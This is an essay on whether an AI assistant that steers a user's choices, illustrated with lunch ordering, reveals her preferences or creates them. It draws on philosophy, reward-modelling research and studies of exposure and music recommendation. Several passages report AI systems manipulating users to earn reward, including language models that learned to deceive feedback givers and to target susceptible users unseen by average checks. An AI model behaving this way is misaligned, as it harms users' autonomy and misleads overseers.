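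The owner's power in this model is limited because the customer can go elsewhere. Suppose the café next door offers her a lunch worth 7. When the assistant asks about the curry, neither the curry at 6 nor the rest at 4.5 is good enough, so she leaves and the owner earns nothing. If the assistant had shown her all three dishes separately, she would have stayed for the soup. An owner who doesn't know how good the customer's alternatives are therefore does best to give every dish some chance of appearing. But if she has nowhere else to go and takes the assistant's suggestions at face value, the most profitable approach is to show her only the curry. Someone who has stopped looking at menus because her assistant orders every lunch is close to that position.

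## Does trying something reveal a preference or create it?

Suppose the assistant gets the office worker to eat curry for a month, and she then says she likes it much better than soup. Perhaps she would have loved this curry all along and only needed to taste it, or perhaps eating it for a month gave her the taste for it. The case for steering relies on her later judging that she is better off. But if the month created her liking, she might have said the same after a month of the stew, and her approval doesn't show that the assistant helped her discover anything.

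If an assistant steers a user toward a curry she has not tried, her later approval is good evidence that it suited her only if she would probably have disapproved of a poor match. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the curry suits her, meaning that she would have liked it on a fair first tasting. If trials only reveal preferences, she approves only if it suits her, so her approval proves that it does. But suppose that after a month of curry, 95% of the people it suits approve of it, and so do 60% of the people it doesn't suit. Her approval then raises the chance that it suited her only from 30% to about 40%.

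A created taste can still be worth having. Many people had to learn to like black coffee or opera, and they enjoy these things no less. If the office worker enjoys lunch more than she used to, she has gained something. But the same would be true of any other taste the assistant could have given her, so its designers need a reason for choosing curry. They can't say she would have wanted it if she had known what it was like.

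Trying something can also partly reveal a preference and partly create it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines that he has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste if he tried it. Steering is easiest to defend in cases like this, where the trial creates a desire for something the person was already disposed to enjoy.

### Whether anyone could compare all the options

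The idea of an informed preference depends on there being a fact about what the office worker would choose if she knew what every option was like. Several philosophers have doubted that there is such a fact. Velleman objected to Brandt's test of vivid reflection on the grounds that we can represent the same fact in words, pictures or imagination, and each may affect our desires differently. Loeb (1995) also criticises Brandt over how the facts are presented, and concludes that philosophers should abandon the full-information approach.

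The order of experiences affects what each one is like, so giving people the experience itself does not avoid this problem. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel uses the example of a first kiss. Someone who has kissed many people can't find out what it would have been like to kiss a particular person first. A judge who had to sample every possible life would have the same trouble with almost every experience.

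Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument as a choice between two kinds of judge. One lives the lives in sequence and remembers them all, so she never experiences the later ones as a newcomer would. The other forgets each life before starting the next, so she experiences each one fresh. But her verdicts at different times may conflict, and we would need a rule for combining them.

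The order in which someone tries things can affect which one they prefer. Suppose an office worker would rate soup 6 and noodles 5 if she tried the soup first, but noodles 7 and soup 5 if she tried the noodles first. She would prefer whichever dish she tried first, so an assistant could determine her preference by choosing the order.

Sobel describes how to deal with such cases. To find someone's favourite ice cream, a careful tester would have her cleanse her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry each time and vary the order. Averaged over both orders, the noodles score 6 and the soup 5.5, so she slightly prefers the noodles. We can tell that this is a better test without knowing the right answer in advance. It works because the effect of one tasting wears off before the next, which isn't true of experiences like a first kiss.

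Sobel still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being, though he grants that they face other serious objections. Gwern suggests that Sobel's earlier argument asks too much by requiring a judge who never makes mistakes. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis Gwern summarises, would compare lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. A commenter on Gwern's post adds that some pairs of lives may have no ranking. These replies are quite convincing for lunch, where the assistant only has to find out which dish she would prefer.

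Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also asks why a fully informed version of someone should have any authority over her. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what she cares about. The office worker might admire people who live simply, and see no reason to defer to a version of herself who had dined everywhere and lost that ideal. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals are themselves among a person's motivations, so the informed version of her would start out with them. That helps, but she might reasonably worry that she would lose her ideals in the process of becoming informed.

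### Experiences that change the person

Rosati gives examples of choices that would turn us into different people, such as between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business. Whichever we choose, we come to value some of what it contains. The philosopher L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* is about this problem.

Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, as tasting durian for the first time does. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most. Tasting durian rarely does this, but having a child is often transformative in both ways.

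In L. A. Paul's best-known example, you have one chance to become a vampire. Your friends have all done it, and they say that it is wonderful and that no human can understand what it is like. You can't imagine the life well enough to judge it, and you can't safely rely on your friends, because they are judging by vampire standards. You will probably be glad if you become a vampire, but you may well also be glad if you don't.

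Paul concludes that we can't make such choices in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how good it would be for us. She suggests we ask instead whether we want to find out who we would become. Someone could decide to have a child for that reason without pretending to know that she will like it.

One reply is that other people's experience is still evidence. If nine in ten people like you are satisfied after moving abroad, you can expect to be satisfied too. Paul can accept this prediction and still ask why satisfaction by the standards you would have afterwards should decide whether you move. That satisfaction can't decide it if you would be equally satisfied at home.

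The difference between durian and vampires matters a lot for an assistant. A new curry is like durian, since the office worker can't know its taste in advance but will be much the same person after lunch. Joining a religious order or having a child is more like becoming a vampire. It could change what she values, so if the assistant steers her toward it, her later gratitude won't show that it judged her correctly. Paul's proposal also gives the assistant very little to do, because only the worker can say whether she wants to find out what the new life is like.

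### Two standards and eight ways to choose

Computer scientists have described the same problem in a formal model. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the usual picture, in which an AI system takes a series of actions and tries to maximise a total reward that stands for what a person wants. They let that reward depend on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which covers everything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change it. The total over H steps is then

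$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

where s<sub>t</sub> is the situation at step t and a<sub>t</sub> is what the system does. The difficulty is which θ to use at each step, since she may evaluate the same action differently before and after the system has influenced her.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first showing scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing scores +100. After two showings the total is zero, and from the third onwards the system scores higher by influencing him than by leaving him alone.

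A version about lunch shows how the possible objectives differ. Suppose the office worker values soup at 6 and curry at 3, but eating curry once would permanently raise curry to 9 and lower soup to 4. The assistant will order ten lunches for her, and without it she would eat soup every day. The table shows what the assistant would order under each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

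| Objective | Which evaluation counts | What it orders | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each lunch | Curry (84, against 60 for soup) | Rewards changing her into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | Hers at the end, applied to all ten lunches | Curry (90, against 60) | Ignores whatever she objected to at the start |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Soup (60, against 30) | Can lock in her starting preferences |
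| Natural shifts | The ones she would have had without the assistant | Soup (60, against 30) | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each lunch, but the assistant may not alter how her tastes develop | Soup | May leave the assistant almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | Hers now, for this lunch only | Soup (6, against 3) | Misses all later effects, good or bad |
| Privileged | Whichever one the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Someone has to decide which is correct |
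| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have must rate the result at least as good as having no assistant | Soup | Often permits only inaction |

The objectives that favour soup aren't always safe. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his initial evaluation would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

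Some of these objectives resemble current practice. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to using real-time reward, because people click according to how they feel at the time. The usual way of training language models on human ratings is closer to final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

The model also shows why before-and-after ratings can't settle whether a trial revealed a preference or created one. Suppose the office worker would always have enjoyed the curry at 9 but wrongly expected to value it at 3, and her rating of the soup dropped to 4 because she now had something better to compare it with. Since θ includes beliefs as well as tastes, the table has exactly the same numbers as before. Most people would want the assistant to order the curry in this case, but would be more doubtful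 if it had changed her palate. Carroll and colleagues point out more generally that the same influence can seem desirable under a different story with the same mathematical structure, so the structure alone may not identify the right objective.

Richard Pettigrew argues instead, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), that a person should give some weight to her past, present and future values when she decides. If the office worker's evaluation after the curry has weight w and her evaluation before it has weight 1 − w, ten soups score 60 − 20w and ten curries score 30 + 60w. The curry wins if w is above 0.375. This avoids picking one standard, but an assistant's designers would have to pick the weight, and a small change in it could reverse the answer. It would be better to let the office worker set the weight, perhaps by asking how much she minds her tastes changing. Carroll and colleagues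 acknowledge that their model cannot directly express such a preference.

Later work has made the worry about final reward more concrete. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and others, including Carroll, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users when that earned better ratings. They could also learn to target susceptible users who made up only 2% of the total and behave well with everyone else, which a check of average behaviour could easily miss.

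### Liking what is familiar

Psychologists have shown that people can come to like something just by encountering it repeatedly, which is called the mere exposure effect. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of strangers, some as many as 25 times. People guessed that the words they had seen more often had nicer meanings, and they preferred the faces they had seen more often.

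Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis of more than 200 experiments found an average correlation of about 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounted for only about 7% of the variation in liking. A 2017 meta-analysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues found that liking rises with repetition and then falls.

There seems to be little anyone could discover about a nonsense word by seeing it 25 times, so exposure must create most of the liking in that case. Food is less clear. Patricia Pliner had students taste unfamiliar fruit juices up to 20 times and found that they preferred the ones they had tasted more often. They may have been getting used to the juices or learning to notice flavours they had missed in the first few sips.

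This makes it difficult to decide how many trials the assistant should encourage. The hot stove effect is a reason to try the curry more than once, but after twenty plates, the office worker's opinion may depend partly on how often she has eaten it. Two or three plates on ordinary days, with soup in between, would guard against an unlucky start without making the curry very familiar.

### Liking what one has chosen

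Choosing something may also make people like it more. In a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm, women rated eight household products, chose one of two to take home, and then rated all eight again. On average, they rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists repeated this design for decades and usually took this change in ratings as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

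In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the gap could widen even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose the office worker's true values are 7 for curry and 5 for soup, but her ratings are a little random, and today she gives both a 6. If she is offered one of them, she will probably take the curry, because she prefers it. When she rates them again, her ratings will tend to be closer to 7 and 5. The gap has grown by 2, but only because her choice gave the researcher information that the first ratings lacked.

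Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate everything twice before choosing. The gap between the options they later chose and rejected still widened from the first rating to the second, even though they had not yet chosen. Researchers have since used groups like this as controls and looked for extra widening in people who chose after the first rating and before the second. A 2021 meta-analysis of 43 such studies, by Hadar Enisman and colleagues, found that choosing still made a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the effect remains after correcting for the flaw Chen and Risen identified.

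In a 2010 experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues, people thought they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed by too fast to read, but the screen showed only meaningless symbols. They later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked. Their choices can't have revealed an earlier preference, since they had nothing to base a choice on. When a computer made the choice for them, their ratings didn't change in this way.

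This is a problem for anyone who prefers gentle steering. If the assistant persuades the office worker to choose the curry herself, making that choice may lead her to like it a little more. That effect should be weaker if the assistant sends the curry instead of her soup, so her verdict may be better evidence about the dish, provided she isn't too annoyed to judge it fairly. This doesn't justify overriding her, but the assistant should discount her approval somewhat when she made the choice herself. The same applies to the people in Levitt's study who thought they had been right to make a change.

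This doubt applies less to the London commuters. Those who switched routes after the strike may have grown fond of their new route, but the minutes they saved didn't depend on how they felt about it. When part of a benefit can be measured, we don't have to rely only on a person's approval to tell whether she found something better.

### What steered listeners did afterwards

Music is well suited to studying lasting changes in preference, because people can try a lot of it and streaming services record what each listener plays. *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed and inconclusive on whether recommendation systems reinforce people's existing preferences.

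In earlier research, Liang and Willemsen got people to explore music genres further from their usual taste with simple nudges, such as listing those genres first. In a follow-up, *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior* (2022), they had people use a genre exploration tool over six weeks. The tool's default, which started people closer to or further from their usual taste, influenced what they chose in the next session, but this influence later faded. Over the six weeks, people's top tracks on Spotify moved somewhat closer to the genre they were exploring. They had picked that genre themselves, so the change may partly reflect an existing interest. It also happened while they were using the tool, so it doesn't show whether the new listening would last without it.

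Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, checked what happened after the recommendations stopped. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't often listen to electronic music, and analysed the responses of 94. After four weeks without recommendations, participants listened to a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. One group heard twenty different genres of electronic music and the other heard only trance. The researchers questioned participants again four weeks after the mixes stopped.

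People said they were more open to listening to electronic music just after the four weeks of mixes, but a month later the increase was no longer statistically significant. By then, the share open to at least an hour a week had risen from 73% to 86% in the varied group and from 76% to 82% in the trance group, changes that could be due to chance. Porcaro and colleagues conclude that openness depends heavily on exposure and fades quickly when the exposure ends. A separate test of people's automatic associations with the genre moved slightly toward neutral, so the twenty sessions didn't leave people with an unconscious liking for it.

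What people learned about the music lasted better. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. After the mixes, about half did, and the figure was similar a month later. The trance group, who had heard few acoustic instruments, hardly changed their minds. This fits the idea that trials inform people, though people can learn that a genre is varied without wanting to hear more of it.

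The group that heard varied mixes tended to like them less, but they were also more curious. In a typical session, 15 of them opened an optional playlist of the full tracks, compared with 9 in the trance group. An assistant that went only by immediate ratings would choose the trance, even though the varied mixes led more people to explore on their own.

At the end of the study, participants also recalled how they had felt before, during and after it. On average, they rated their appreciation of electronic music at 3.07 out of 5 before the study and 3.67 after it. But because they gave both ratings at the end, they may have misremembered how much they used to like the music. To find out whether it had broadened the office worker's tastes, an assistant would do better to compare answers she gave before and after trying its suggestions, and to look at what she orders when nobody is suggesting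 anything.

Both groups heard electronic music, so the study can't show how much people's attitudes would have changed without hearing it. It also measured people's stated openness more than their free choices. Neither music study therefore shows that steering leaves people with lasting new tastes, whether it reveals those tastes or creates them.

The lasting rise in late-night viewing in Luo and colleagues' video experiment doesn't show this either, because the recommender kept steering people toward celebrity videos after the campaign ended.

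### A test that would separate the two

In a better test, the assistant would promote some dishes that suit people and some that don't. Researchers could recruit people who agree to try new food, knowing that some of it might not suit them. Each person's list would include two dishes she hadn't tried, one that people with similar tastes usually keep ordering and one that they usually give up after several plates. For four weeks, the assistant would promote the good match, the poor match or neither, chosen at random for each person.

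After that, the promotion would have to stop completely. The app would go back to its old order, and the assistant would ignore everything it had learned during the four weeks. Three months later, the researchers would record what people ordered from the full menu. Someone unconnected with the assistant would ask the same people whether they were glad to have tried the dish, then explain how the assistant had promoted it and ask again.

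If trials mostly reveal preferences, we would expect people to keep ordering the good match and drop the poor one, but if trials mostly create preferences, we would expect them to keep ordering and enjoying whichever dish the assistant promoted. The result would probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose promotion raises the share of people who regularly order the good match by 30 percentage points, and the share who regularly order the poor match by 6. If exposure creates liking equally for both dishes, it accounts for about a fifth of the increase for the good match. The true share could be higher, since people may grow fond of a dish more easily if it already suits them.

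The researchers could check this by having everyone try the other dish too. If people had discovered what they like, they should mostly prefer the good match, whichever dish they started with. If each group still preferred the dish the assistant had promoted to them, the promotion would have shaped their preferences.

The study would have to be much bigger than the one on electronic music. If 10% of people would order the poor match anyway, researchers would need about 490 people in each group, or nearly 1,500 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 16%. A delivery company could recruit that many quite easily. But someone else should analyse the results, because the company might profit from a finding that people are grateful for whatever it promotes.

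Even a clear result would apply only to trials that people can easily stop and compare. Researchers can't ethically assign people to have children or join a monastery, let alone pick people they expect it to suit badly. Matched comparisons might show whether parents and non-parents are equally satisfied with their lives. But if they were, someone deciding whether to have a child still wouldn't know which standard to judge the choice by.
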